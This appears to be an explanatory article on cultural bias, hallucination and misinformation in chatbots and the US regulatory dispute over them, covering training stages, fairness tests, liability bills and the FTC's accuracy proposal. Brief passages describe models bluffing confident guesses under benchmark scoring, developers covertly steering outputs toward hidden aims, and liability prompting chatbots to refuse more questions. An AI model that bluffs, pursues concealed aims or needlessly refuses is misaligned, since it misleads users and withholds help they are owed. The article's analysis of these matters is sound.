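# Cultural bias, hallucination and misinformation in chatbots, and the dispute over how to regulate them

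## What bias, fairness and hallucination mean in a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn how language usually continues from very large collections of text and use this to generate new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimated that almost a billion people use such general-purpose systems. People use them to look up medical and legal questions, ask for advice about work and family, and sometimes sort job applicants.

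The public argument about chatbots centres on two faults, cultural bias and hallucination. A model is culturally biased if its answers systematically reflect the values, knowledge or stereotypes of some cultures more than others. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was working from. Regulators, campaigners, courts and researchers disagree about who should deal with these faults and whether correcting for bias can itself make an answer less accurate.

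### How a chatbot is made, and where the faults get in

A model's developer, the company that builds it, begins by gathering text from across the internet. Staff remove duplicates and harmful material and try to keep a range of topics and languages. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that filters used at this stage to select "quality" text may exclude some people's writing more than others'.

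In the next stage, pre-training, the model receives a passage and predicts the next word (or, more precisely, the next "token", which may be only part of a word). A training algorithm compares the prediction with the word that follows in the text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, to make the right word slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over a huge amount of text, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly, though nothing in the procedure checks whether the continuation is true.

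Much of the training text is in English, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) points out that English advice writing (self-help books, relationship forums, therapy transcripts) is heavily individualist. A model that learned from it may well advise a user to put her own wishes before her family's. Bias also has causes other than the amount of text in each language. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) tested models on 58,086 names and other terms associated with Arab or Western culture, and found a wider gap between the two cultures in Arabic than in English. In Arabic, the models did badly even on some terms that were very common in their training text, because the same word had several meanings or also occurred in other languages that use the Arabic script. Naous and Xu attribute this to the software that splits text into tokens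 by frequency. If they are right, adding more Arabic text will not be enough to fix the problem.

Invented facts enter at the same stage. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot infer a stranger's birthday from patterns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a base model will make such errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. On their account, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They asked one leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

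Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, which shapes its behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards. They usually start by training it on sample requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind (preference optimisation, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known form). In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) repeat a common worry that if most raters come from rich Western democracies, the rewards will favour the assumptions of those places.

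A chatbot's values may depend more on the sample answers it learns from than on the people who rate its answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics to small Llama and Qwen models at intervals during post-training, and had another model class each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. The sample answers shifted the models' values most. When a Llama model learned from real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of the training. The same model moved 15 points towards support when it learned from a set of machine-written instructions instead. Later training on ratings changed little, since the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed almost the same values. When the researchers built pairs that did differ, the ratings moved the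 model as well. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, however, found that tuning to preferences did open gaps across dialects and in opinions from and about different countries.

Post-training also reduces invention, but the way developers score their models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, in which the model says it does not know. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns zero. Kalai and his co-authors compare this to students bluffing on an exam.

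Finally, the developer or a separate company, called the deployer, puts the model to use. An airline, for example, may run its customer-service chatbot on another firm's model. The deployer adds instructions and filters, and often a web search. Search brings newer facts into the answers, but also errors from the sources it finds. The user's language also affects the answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that small and mid-sized open models gave answers that differed in quality and cultural context when asked the same open-ended question in different languages.

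Researchers have not settled how much each stage contributes to the cultural lean. Much of the evidence comes from value surveys, such as the World Values Survey, which pollsters give to national samples and researchers then give to models. Sometimes researchers add cultural prompting, telling the model to answer as a person from a named country would. An early and much-cited study by Tao and colleagues attributed the Western lean it found to the training text. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) disputes this, arguing that if the text were responsible, a model post-trained on Arabic writing ought to move towards Arab values, and the one Arabic model in the paper did not. It attributes the finding instead to the instrument, a ten-question probe in English. One model is thin evidence for so broad a conclusion, but the objection is serious for anyone who wants to write such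 a test into a rule.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers commonly divide the harms of biased systems into two kinds, a distinction from Barocas, Crawford and colleagues (2017) that *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) sets out. In a harm of allocation, a system withholds an opportunity or resource from some people, such as a job, a loan or a place on a course. In a harm of representation, it portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves the group out. A chatbot that describes every engineer as a man causes a harm of representation, even if nobody loses a job as a result.

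Harms of allocation are easier to study because they happen in separate transactions that an auditor can count. Harms of representation build up slowly in what people believe, and they often underlie harms of allocation. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) propose separating what a system does from its effect in the world. This distinction is useful in practice because a tester can count the stereotypes in a thousand answers but cannot tell from that count whether anyone's beliefs changed.

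A hiring study by Rao and colleagues shows how cultural bias can lead to a harm of allocation. According to Bhandari's *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), the researchers had language models score interview transcripts from Indian and British job seekers. Changing names to signal a different caste or religion did not by itself affect the scores. The Indian candidates still scored lower because the models favoured Western habits of speech, such as longer and more complex sentences. This resembles what lawyers call disparate impact, where a rule or system that does not mention a protected group still produces a worse result for that group, whether or not anyone intended it.

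### Why the usual fairness tests fit free text badly

Computer scientists worked out their main fairness tests for classifiers, programs that return a yes or a no. Take a bank's model that predicts who will repay a loan. Let A be the applicant's group, Y the truth (1 if the person would repay) and Ŷ the model's prediction. Three tests are common:

| Test | What must be equal across groups | In words |
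|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 given A) | The same share of each group gets a yes |
| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y and A) | Good payers have the same chance of a yes in each group, and so do bad payers |
| Calibration (equal precision) | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1 and A) | A yes is right equally often in each group |

The fairness tests can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A model that predicts perfectly would approve 60 from the first group and 40 from the second, passing equalized odds and calibration but failing demographic parity. To approve 50 from each group, the bank would have to refuse ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not. Much of the later dispute over fairness and accuracy concerns this trade-off. Real models, however, never predict perfectly, and the records they learn from may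 reflect past discrimination.

Fairness tests are harder to apply to a chatbot. When a user asks how to tell her parents that she is leaving her job, the answer is not a yes or no that can be counted, and there is no agreed truth to compare it with. Anthis and colleagues add that the tests assume a known population, such as the defendants in one court district, whereas people of all kinds use a general chatbot for all kinds of purposes. Hiding sensitive facts does not work either, because some tasks depend on them. A story in which Alice has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal loses its sense without the word "Portugal". Sex may be irrelevant to a loan but essential to a diagnosis. Finally, two models that each pass a fairness test can fail it once an engineer connects them.

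From this Anthis and colleagues conclude that a generally fair language model is not achievable, though they concede that they have not proved this mathematically and that new frameworks might make one possible. They recommend testing a system in a particular use, with the harms of that use in mind. For example, a chatbot that ranks applicants for one employer does a job close to a classifier's, so an auditor can at least compare outcomes.

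### Inventing, repeating and deceiving

Some hallucinations contradict what the user has just supplied. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time, although there is only one. Other hallucinations contradict facts about the outside world, as the wrong birthdays do.

Misinformation is a wider term that covers false or misleading claims in circulation, whether a chatbot invents them or picks them up from its sources. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which places a machine-written summary above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. The model had repeated the claim from a web page, not invented it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts this as a hallucination, which is right if the term covers any false output. Teaching a model to abstain when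 it lacks an answer would not have prevented this error, but better judgement of sources might have.

Deliberate deception is a separate problem because a person intends it. Someone who has a chatbot write fake news articles gets the output they asked for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies manipulation under malicious use and fabricated information under malfunctions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes similar distinctions. Its contents list, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, has separate entries for "confabulation", "harmful bias and homogenization" and "information integrity".

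NIST calls hallucination "confabulation". Although "hallucination" remains the common term, the University of Edinburgh's *AI accuracy* guidance objects that it humanises the software, hides the technical cause of the error and shifts responsibility away from developers.

A chatbot's answer sometimes contains both bias and hallucination. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites tests with a multilingual dataset, SHADES, in which models repeated harmful stereotypes and then fabricated pseudo-scientific reasons for them. A regulator that handled bias and hallucination separately would have trouble classifying such an answer.

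### The complaint that nobody defines "culture"

Anyone who wants to forbid or measure cultural bias has to define culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly did so. The papers used stand-ins instead, such as region (37 of 90) and language (35). This method mostly misses differences within a country, as well as divisions like caste that matter little in Western debates about diversity. The team considers stand-ins sensible because culture is so hard to define, but asks researchers to acknowledge which part of it they are measuring.

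Bhandari's December 2025 review makes the same complaint about "bias". It is a much smaller review, by one author and covering 20 papers. Bhandari writes that the literature fails to define bias accurately, yet by the review's own count 15 of the 20 papers gave a concrete definition. The papers were weaker on other points. Only nine gave a clear reason why the behaviour was wrong, and twelve were vague or silent about which users it affected. These are the gaps that matter to legislators, who have to specify who is harmed and how.

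One exception is *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024), which takes its definition from the anthropologist Leslie White, who located culture in people's beliefs and practices, their dealings with one another and the objects they make. But definitions still differ from paper to paper. *MCEval* (2025) treats cultural bias as fixed notions or stereotypes about a culture. A model could avoid these entirely and still give every user advice based on American norms. *CuBEs*, a benchmark from October 2026, still uses country as a proxy for culture and acknowledges that this risks obscuring local differences.

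### Official concern since 2023

In 2023 a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that contained invented cases, as Kalai and Vempala recount in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In February 2024 Google's Gemini caused a public row by varying the race and sex of people in pictures of historical settings where nearly everyone had been a white man. The same year Air Canada faced legal consequences after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. In July 2024 NIST published its voluntary risk profile, which BABL AI's *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI* describes as a response to Biden's order.

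On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to clarify how Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, applies to AI models. The FTC published a proposed statement on 1 July 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. On 3 August the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, announced that it had joined a call for the agency to withdraw the proposed statement.

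There are three competing positions. The first would require developers to answer for their systems and test them before release. Testing includes red teaming, in which people deliberately look for harmful or faulty outputs, and some advocates want in-group testers, who belong to the social group that an output concerns. The US government's accuracy policy conflicts with this position. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers outputs against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. The third position opposes any official standard of correct answers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth", a principle that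 would apply to an administration of either party.

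## The case for developer accountability and diverse testing

Most campaigners who want developers held accountable for their chatbots argue from product law. A manufacturer can expect to pay if its phone charger starts a fire, and these campaigners want the same for chatbot developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy and research group in Washington, uses this comparison, and all its chatbot proposals start from the principle that "chatbots are products, not people".

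Other supporters care more about who does the testing. They want auditors with a legal right of access, or testers from the communities that a chatbot's answers concern. None of the main proposals includes all of these demands, but they share most of their reasoning.

### Why developers should answer

The argument for holding developers accountable begins with their control over the chatbot. A developer selects the training text, writes or buys the sample answers, hires the raters and picks the release date. These choices affect what the chatbot tells people. Bhatia and colleagues found, for example, that a different set of sample answers can change a model's stance on immigration. Users have no part in these choices. In a July press release, EPIC (2026) complained of chatbots "rushed into the public's hands with little oversight or transparency". If only the company could have prevented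 a fault, it seems fair to hold it responsible.

Users also have difficulty protecting themselves, because they tend to ask about things they don't know. The US standards agency, NIST, makes this point in its guide to the risks of generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It defines confabulation, its word for hallucination, as the "production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The confident tone leads people to believe the content and act on it. NIST gives the example of a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis from a faulty summary of a patient's records. The doctor could check the summary only by reading the records, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

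Bias is even harder for a user to notice. A woman who receives timid advice about asking for a raise cannot see what the chatbot told a man who asked the same thing, and only the company can compare the two conversations.

But the company's staff can test for a stereotype only if someone on the team has heard of it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gave this as a reason for organising its own tests. According to IMDA's *Stress-testing AI*, published in January 2025, most testing covers universal risks and neglects non-Western contexts, and latent stereotypes are likely to go unnoticed in standard development. Users are then the first to encounter them. For example, a tester in California whose checklist covers race and gender might never test for caste stereotypes.

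Companies can invite outsiders to look for problems their own staff miss, and some have. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, remembers social media companies opening internal data to researchers around then. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) describes how they later withdrew that access. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. A year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. US law gave the researchers no right to the data, so the companies could change the terms.

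Campaigners conclude from this kind of history that large technology companies "cannot be trusted to self-regulate", as EPIC (2026) told Maryland senators in March. They also do not trust the companies to help draft the rules. In September, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes*, that technology companies were trying to shape state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

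### The People-First bill and New Jersey's A5607

EPIC's main proposal is a model bill that legislators can copy and adapt. It wrote the bill with the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology. The groups first released it in early 2026, and the current version, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), dates from June. More than 70 organisations support it. Legislators had introduced versions in seven states by July, when Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal one, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*.

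The bill covers any automated system that generates information in a way that simulates conversation. It defines a "chatbot provider" as anyone who creates, distributes or otherwise makes such a system available. This includes both developers and deployers, so if an airline runs its customer-service chatbot on another firm's model, both companies would be providers. Another federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, is narrower and extends liability to deployers who substantially alter or misuse a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

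Section 7 of the model bill classes chatbots as products for product liability purposes and gives providers a duty to ensure that the use of their chatbots does not cause injury. A provider is liable for any injury it causes a user through the chatbot, even if it "exercised all reasonable care" in design and distribution, and even if it had no contract with the user.

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that two medicines are safe to take together, and she ends up in hospital. Under fault-based liability, she would have to show that the company was careless, perhaps by skipping a test that its competitors run, and the company would hold most of the evidence. Under section 7, she would have to show only that the chatbot caused her injury, and the company would owe her damages even if it had run every reasonable test.

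On its face this goes further than ordinary strict liability, under which the claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, because the clause on injuries to users does not mention defects. But the clause that classes chatbots as products brings in a body of law in which defects matter a great deal. Courts would have to work out how the two clauses fit together.

Some supporters of accountability want less than this. The title of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a "duty of care". Under ordinary negligence law, a company meets that duty by acting reasonably. Other supporters look to judges more than legislators. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that US courts should make the companies responsible.

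New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026, follows the model closely but differs in some details. *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026) reprints the official statement of the bill's contents.

| | Model bill (June 2026) | New Jersey A5607 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Provider liable for a user's injury despite all reasonable care | The same |
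| Risks to assess | Death, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies; emotional dependence; compulsive use | "Risks of harm to users" |
| Timing | Provider publishes information on the assessment at least quarterly | Provider assesses monthly |
| Limit on keeping chat logs | Five years | Two years |
| Users' lawsuits over breaches of the bill's rules | Privacy and disclosure rules only; $5,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | Certain provisions only; $5,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater |

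On 19 October the Assembly's public safety committee approved A5607 by five votes to one, with one abstention. Beverly Brown Ruggia, speaking for CFA and New Jersey Citizen Action, told members that "we can't rely on promises by tech CEOs". Joe Danielsen, the committee's chair and a sponsor of the bill, described it as a matter of providers "taking care not to cause injury", which is milder than the bill's text. Carol Murphy voted yes but had reservations, and Pizarro noted unresolved questions about the bill's geographic scope.

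Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that A5607 was still before the Assembly's appropriations committee in mid-November. It would need to pass both chambers and then go to the governor. Giella also describes a rival New Jersey bill, A5090, with penalties of $20,000 per violation for platforms that fail to prevent specified harmful conduct. A5090 includes the defence that A5607 would take away, for companies that made reasonable efforts. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law are narrower than A5607 because they focus on chatbots built for social or emotional relationships, while A5607 would also cover general-purpose and customer-service chatbots.

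The model bill is broad, but it does not mention cultural bias or hallucination. EPIC lists "bias reinforcement" among the harms of chatbots, but the bill's risk assessments cover suicide, dependence and compulsive use. A chatbot could invent court cases or repeat stereotypes without affecting the results. The bill's closest provision to a rule on false answers is a ban on implying that a chatbot's output is equivalent to the work of a licensed doctor, lawyer or other professional. The bill does not change existing anti-discrimination law.

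A hallucination that injured a user would still fall under section 7, as in the case of the two medicines. Cultural bias fits the section less well, because a demeaning portrayal of a group rarely causes one user an injury for which a court could set damages. When an employer uses a chatbot to score job interviews, the rejected applicant may not be a "user". A private person is also not a user when a chatbot invents a crime about them, the situation behind complaints by the privacy group noyb. The model bill's general duty to prevent injury is not confined to users and might help such people, but in New Jersey's version the duty concerns injury "to a user", according to the official statement.

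The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) is aimed more directly at false answers. It would impose liability when a chatbot gives a user misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information that results in financial loss or other demonstrable harm. That would cover a customer who lost money because of a wrong answer about a refund, without any argument over whether lost money counts as an "injury".

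### Belli's argument for outside audits

Liability takes effect after the damage is done. Belli wants outsiders to be able to find faults earlier, and he objects that current law leaves the search to the companies. He regards the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as the most meaningful rules on AI testing so far, but both depend mainly on self-assessment. The company runs the evaluation and chooses the method, including how to define harmful behaviour, then publishes a safety framework that no third party has to confirm.

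The People-First bill would partly address this objection. Under section 4, a state's attorney general would set the metrics, so a company could no longer choose a favorable definition of harm, though it would still run the assessment itself.

Belli, who worked on the research access rules of the EU's Digital Services Act in 2024, cites that law as a better arrangement. It covers online platforms and gives researchers a right to both public and private data for the study of systemic risks. But chatbots are harder to study than social networks. A researcher can learn something about a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows on public profiles, whereas only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Outsiders therefore have to ask people to donate their chats, which is slow. The People-First bill might make this easier by letting users download their chat logs at any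 time in a form that both people and machines can read, although the provision is presented as a privacy measure.

Belli looks to European food law as a model for the audits. Businesses that sell food are legally responsible for its safety and must have documented procedures. The law defines "safe" and sets out emergency procedures, and national authorities take samples and check them against the definition.

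This model is attractive for some faults. An inspector could ask a chatbot a thousand factual questions and count the false answers, much as a food laboratory counts bacteria. Cultural bias is harder to inspect because an inspector needs a threshold, and researchers have not yet agreed on what they mean by "culture", let alone how much bias is too much. Belli's argument does not depend on having a threshold immediately, since a right of access would be useful to researchers in the meantime. But the sampling and enforcement that make food law work would have to wait until a threshold exists.

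### Diverse teams in official texts

The demand for diverse testing appears in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the agency's general framework for managing AI risks. Under Govern 3.1, decisions about risk should be "informed by a diverse team", for example in demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. Under Map 1.2, the people who work out where and how a system will operate should "reflect demographic diversity" and a range of expertise, and the organisation should document their participation. Organisations should also evaluate fairness and bias and record the results (Measure 2.11).

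NIST's reason is that people with different backgrounds share more of their ideas and assumptions about what a technology is for, which creates chances to spot problems. In comments on NIST's first draft, the software trade group BSA set out its own framework, which similarly advises companies to build teams with diverse perspectives and "lived experiences", and to consult outsiders if the internal team lacks them.

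The NIST framework is voluntary, and its clauses don't require in-group testers. A company could satisfy Govern 3.1 with a diverse committee whose members never use the chatbot. Measure 1.3 comes closer to requiring such testers because it provides for consulting "affected communities", but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the company decides when to consult them. NIST is revising the framework, so these clauses may change.

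NIST's July 2024 guide to generative AI adds definitions that connect the general framework to chatbots. Its category of "harmful bias or homogenization" includes unwanted sameness in a model's outputs and gaps in performance "between sub-groups or languages", which NIST suggests may come from unrepresentative training data. A chatbot that answers well in English and badly in Tamil therefore fits the definition, even if it never produces a stereotype.

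A footnote in the same document makes the definition harder to apply. NIST writes that one needs a baseline to call a gap between groups a harm, and that people disagree about which to use. It therefore picks examples in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI. By that test the Tamil speaker may not have been harmed, because a mediocre chatbot might still be better than none, but someone who compares her with the English speaker will disagree. Anyone who argues that errors fall hardest on absent groups has to say which baseline they are using.

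In November 2024, Singapore's IMDA brought together 54 experts in culture, language and other fields from nine Asian countries to test four language models for stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. Before the event, participants shortlisted the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. The categories covered gender, race and religion, national identity and economic status, with an open category for local concerns such as caste in India. The teams produced more than 1,000 successful prompts. A second round, held online in December, involved 308 testers.

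Letting participants help choose the categories addresses red-teaming researchers' concern about who gets to define problematic behaviour. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raised this concern in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), and also asked whose interests the testing protects. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, and found that most exercises follow the same steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system and invite them to provoke bad behaviour, then analyse the results to fix the system and test later ones.

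Singh and colleagues value this work but object that the events let the public evaluate only systems that companies have already built, with no say in those still in development. Red teams in the armed forces and in computer security, by contrast, often also examine the organisation that made the product. For a chatbot, that might mean counting the bad answers in Tamil and also asking why nobody on the staff could read the language. Singh and colleagues also want a public discussion of what level of safety people may reasonably expect, starting from everyday experiences of harm.

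This demand goes further than the People-First bill, which leaves the risk assessment to the provider and sets no rule about the testers' backgrounds. A legislator could combine the two. In its March testimony on another Maryland bill, H.B. 952, EPIC asked for "testing requirements for chatbot providers". A rule about who does the testing would be a natural addition, though it would also bring the bill into the American dispute over diversity policies.

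### What the case depends on

Even lawmakers who accept the whole argument need to establish some facts before acting on it, including whether the failures persist. Much of the evidence that campaigners and officials cite comes from models that companies have since replaced, including the four that Singapore tested in 2024. A costly testing regime would be harder to justify if newer models rarely hallucinate or stereotype. But continued failures in some languages would strengthen the case for regional testing, even as average scores improve.

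Another is that diverse testers find faults that others miss. This may be self-evident for caste or regional insults, but NIST gives a reason to expect it without measuring it. Singh and colleagues studied how people organise red teaming and did not compare what different teams found. If a team of Asian experts finds a thousand harmful prompts, that shows the prompts exist, but someone would need to give a different team the same models and the same time to show that the experts' backgrounds mattered. The extra work also matters, because in Singapore other people fluent in both English and the regional language had to check each finding.

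The liability proposals also assume that companies will change their conduct if they have to pay for harm. Kara Williams of EPIC (2026) spoke in March in support of Maryland's S.B. 827, a version of the People-First bill, telling senators that it would "require companies to make these systems safer for everyone". For example, a fault might cost users $2 million a year, and a $500,000 test might let the company halve that loss. If the company had to pay for the harm, the test would save it $1 million, more than the test costs. Without liability, the company's only reason to run the test would be to protect its reputation.

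NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, doubts that strict liability suits chatbots. It criticizes a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), which has nearly the same liability wording as the People-First model. NetChoice argues that strict liability suits a brake pad because the part stays the same after manufacture and fails in foreseeable ways. It says that a chatbot changes with each update, that the same answer may help one user and harm another, and that no company can predict every failure before release.

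This argument is not very persuasive about fairness, because if the developer cannot foresee a failure, the user certainly cannot, and strict liability exists partly to decide who pays for accidents that nobody could have prevented. It is more persuasive about incentives. A company cannot test for a fault it cannot anticipate, and the prospect of paying anyway may lead it to add warnings, refuse more questions or withdraw a service. Languages with few paying customers would be the cheapest to drop, which would hurt some of the people the campaigners want to protect. The bills are too recent for anyone to have compared companies' behaviour before and after such a law.

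## Two opposing cases: fairness rules distort answers, and no agency should judge them

The Trump administration opposes fairness rules for chatbots because it believes they make answers less accurate. It has asked the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, to treat hidden adjustments made for the sake of equity as deception.

Many opponents of this plan also distrust official control over what chatbots say, and see this plan as an example of it. They disagree about state laws against AI bias. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers such laws a threat to free speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) defend state rules on decisions such as hiring and housing in a joint comment to the FTC. All of them agree that a federal agency should not decide which answers count as accurate.

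### From federal purchasing to private chatbots

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and truthful about facts. As the three groups point out, it also lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor can meet the order's requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything.

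The three groups accept that the order may be lawful because a government can generally choose what it buys. Trump also wrote in the order that the federal government should be slow to regulate how AI models work when companies sell them to private customers.

In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House told the standards agency NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST is still revising the framework and may cut the clauses on diverse teams. Because the framework is voluntary, anyone could still test with a diverse team, but campaigners would lose an official text that supports their demand.

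Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, went beyond purchasing. It gave the FTC 90 days to issue its policy statement on Section 5 and AI models. The FTC also had to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". A separate part of the order called for a bill to create one national framework for AI. From this, the three groups infer that the drafters knew a policy statement could not override state law by itself.

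The deadline passed in March without a statement. That month TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, reminded the FTC that an order from Trump's first term required public input on important guidance. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), some observers assumed the FTC had dropped the idea, since Colorado had replaced the law that most annoyed the administration.

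The FTC released its proposal on 1 July after a 2–0 vote. In the FTC's (2026) announcement, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for people's experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed.

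### How advertising becomes a promise of accuracy

Under Section 5, a company deceives consumers if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decisions. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes that the FTC does not have to show that any particular customer was misled.

The agency has applied this test to AI before. It acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer, and against Evolv, over claims that its scanners could detect weapons. An investigator can check such claims by trying the product. The new proposal instead concerns the aims a company builds into its system. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) also notes this change.

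The FTC's argument starts with advertising. Its examples include xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and several of them appear in PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC infers from such phrases that the whole industry promises that its systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".

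The FTC cites a figure, originally from Anthropic's research, that more than 90% of users do not check a chatbot's answers any further. It adds that people ask chatbots about their relationships and spiritual lives as well as their homework. In the FTC's view, users reasonably expect the system to be trying to give them the best answer and have no reason to suspect a hidden ideological aim.

A company violates this expectation if it secretly steers the model towards some other goal. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. According to the FTC, a company may be deceiving its customers even if its motive is to obey a state law, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Rozen and Godoy (2026) concluded in the Reuters report *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that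 training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could break federal law.

For example, a student might ask what share of Nobel laureates in physics have been women. If the developer trained the model to give a figure above the true one, and advertises the model as accurate, the FTC's theory fits well. It fits less well if the model gives the right figure and adds a paragraph about the obstacles women faced, which some readers would call useful context and others ideology. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

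Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and that a good motive does not excuse deception. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, objects mainly to the lack of evidence. Under the agency's 1983 policy on deception, slogans that ordinary people do not take seriously are puffery. If a claim is only implied and its meaning is not plain, the FTC needs evidence of what consumers understood by it, such as a survey.

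The proposal contains no such survey. The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but they may expect a mixture of accuracy, safety, legality and tone. The FTC accepts that systems usually have several objectives and that consumers often expect this. Sayyed adds that the FTC's main evidence of companies secretly distorting facts is one news story about an employee's remarks.

The FTC could fill these gaps by using its legal powers to demand information from companies, as it did in 2025 when it questioned seven chatbot operators about child safety. Sayyed suggests a similar inquiry into what AI companies promise, what their customers expect and whether the suspected steering happens. Without that evidence, the agency is only assuming that customers have the expectation it is asking companies to meet.

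### Why hallucination is exempt

The FTC excludes ordinary hallucinations from its proposal because the promise it has inferred is to aim for the best answer within technical limits. A model that gives the student a wrong figure because it never learned the right one has failed within those limits. If it gave the same figure because its developer wanted a higher one, the student would be equally misinformed, but the answer would count as deceptive steering because the model's aim would differ from the one advertised.

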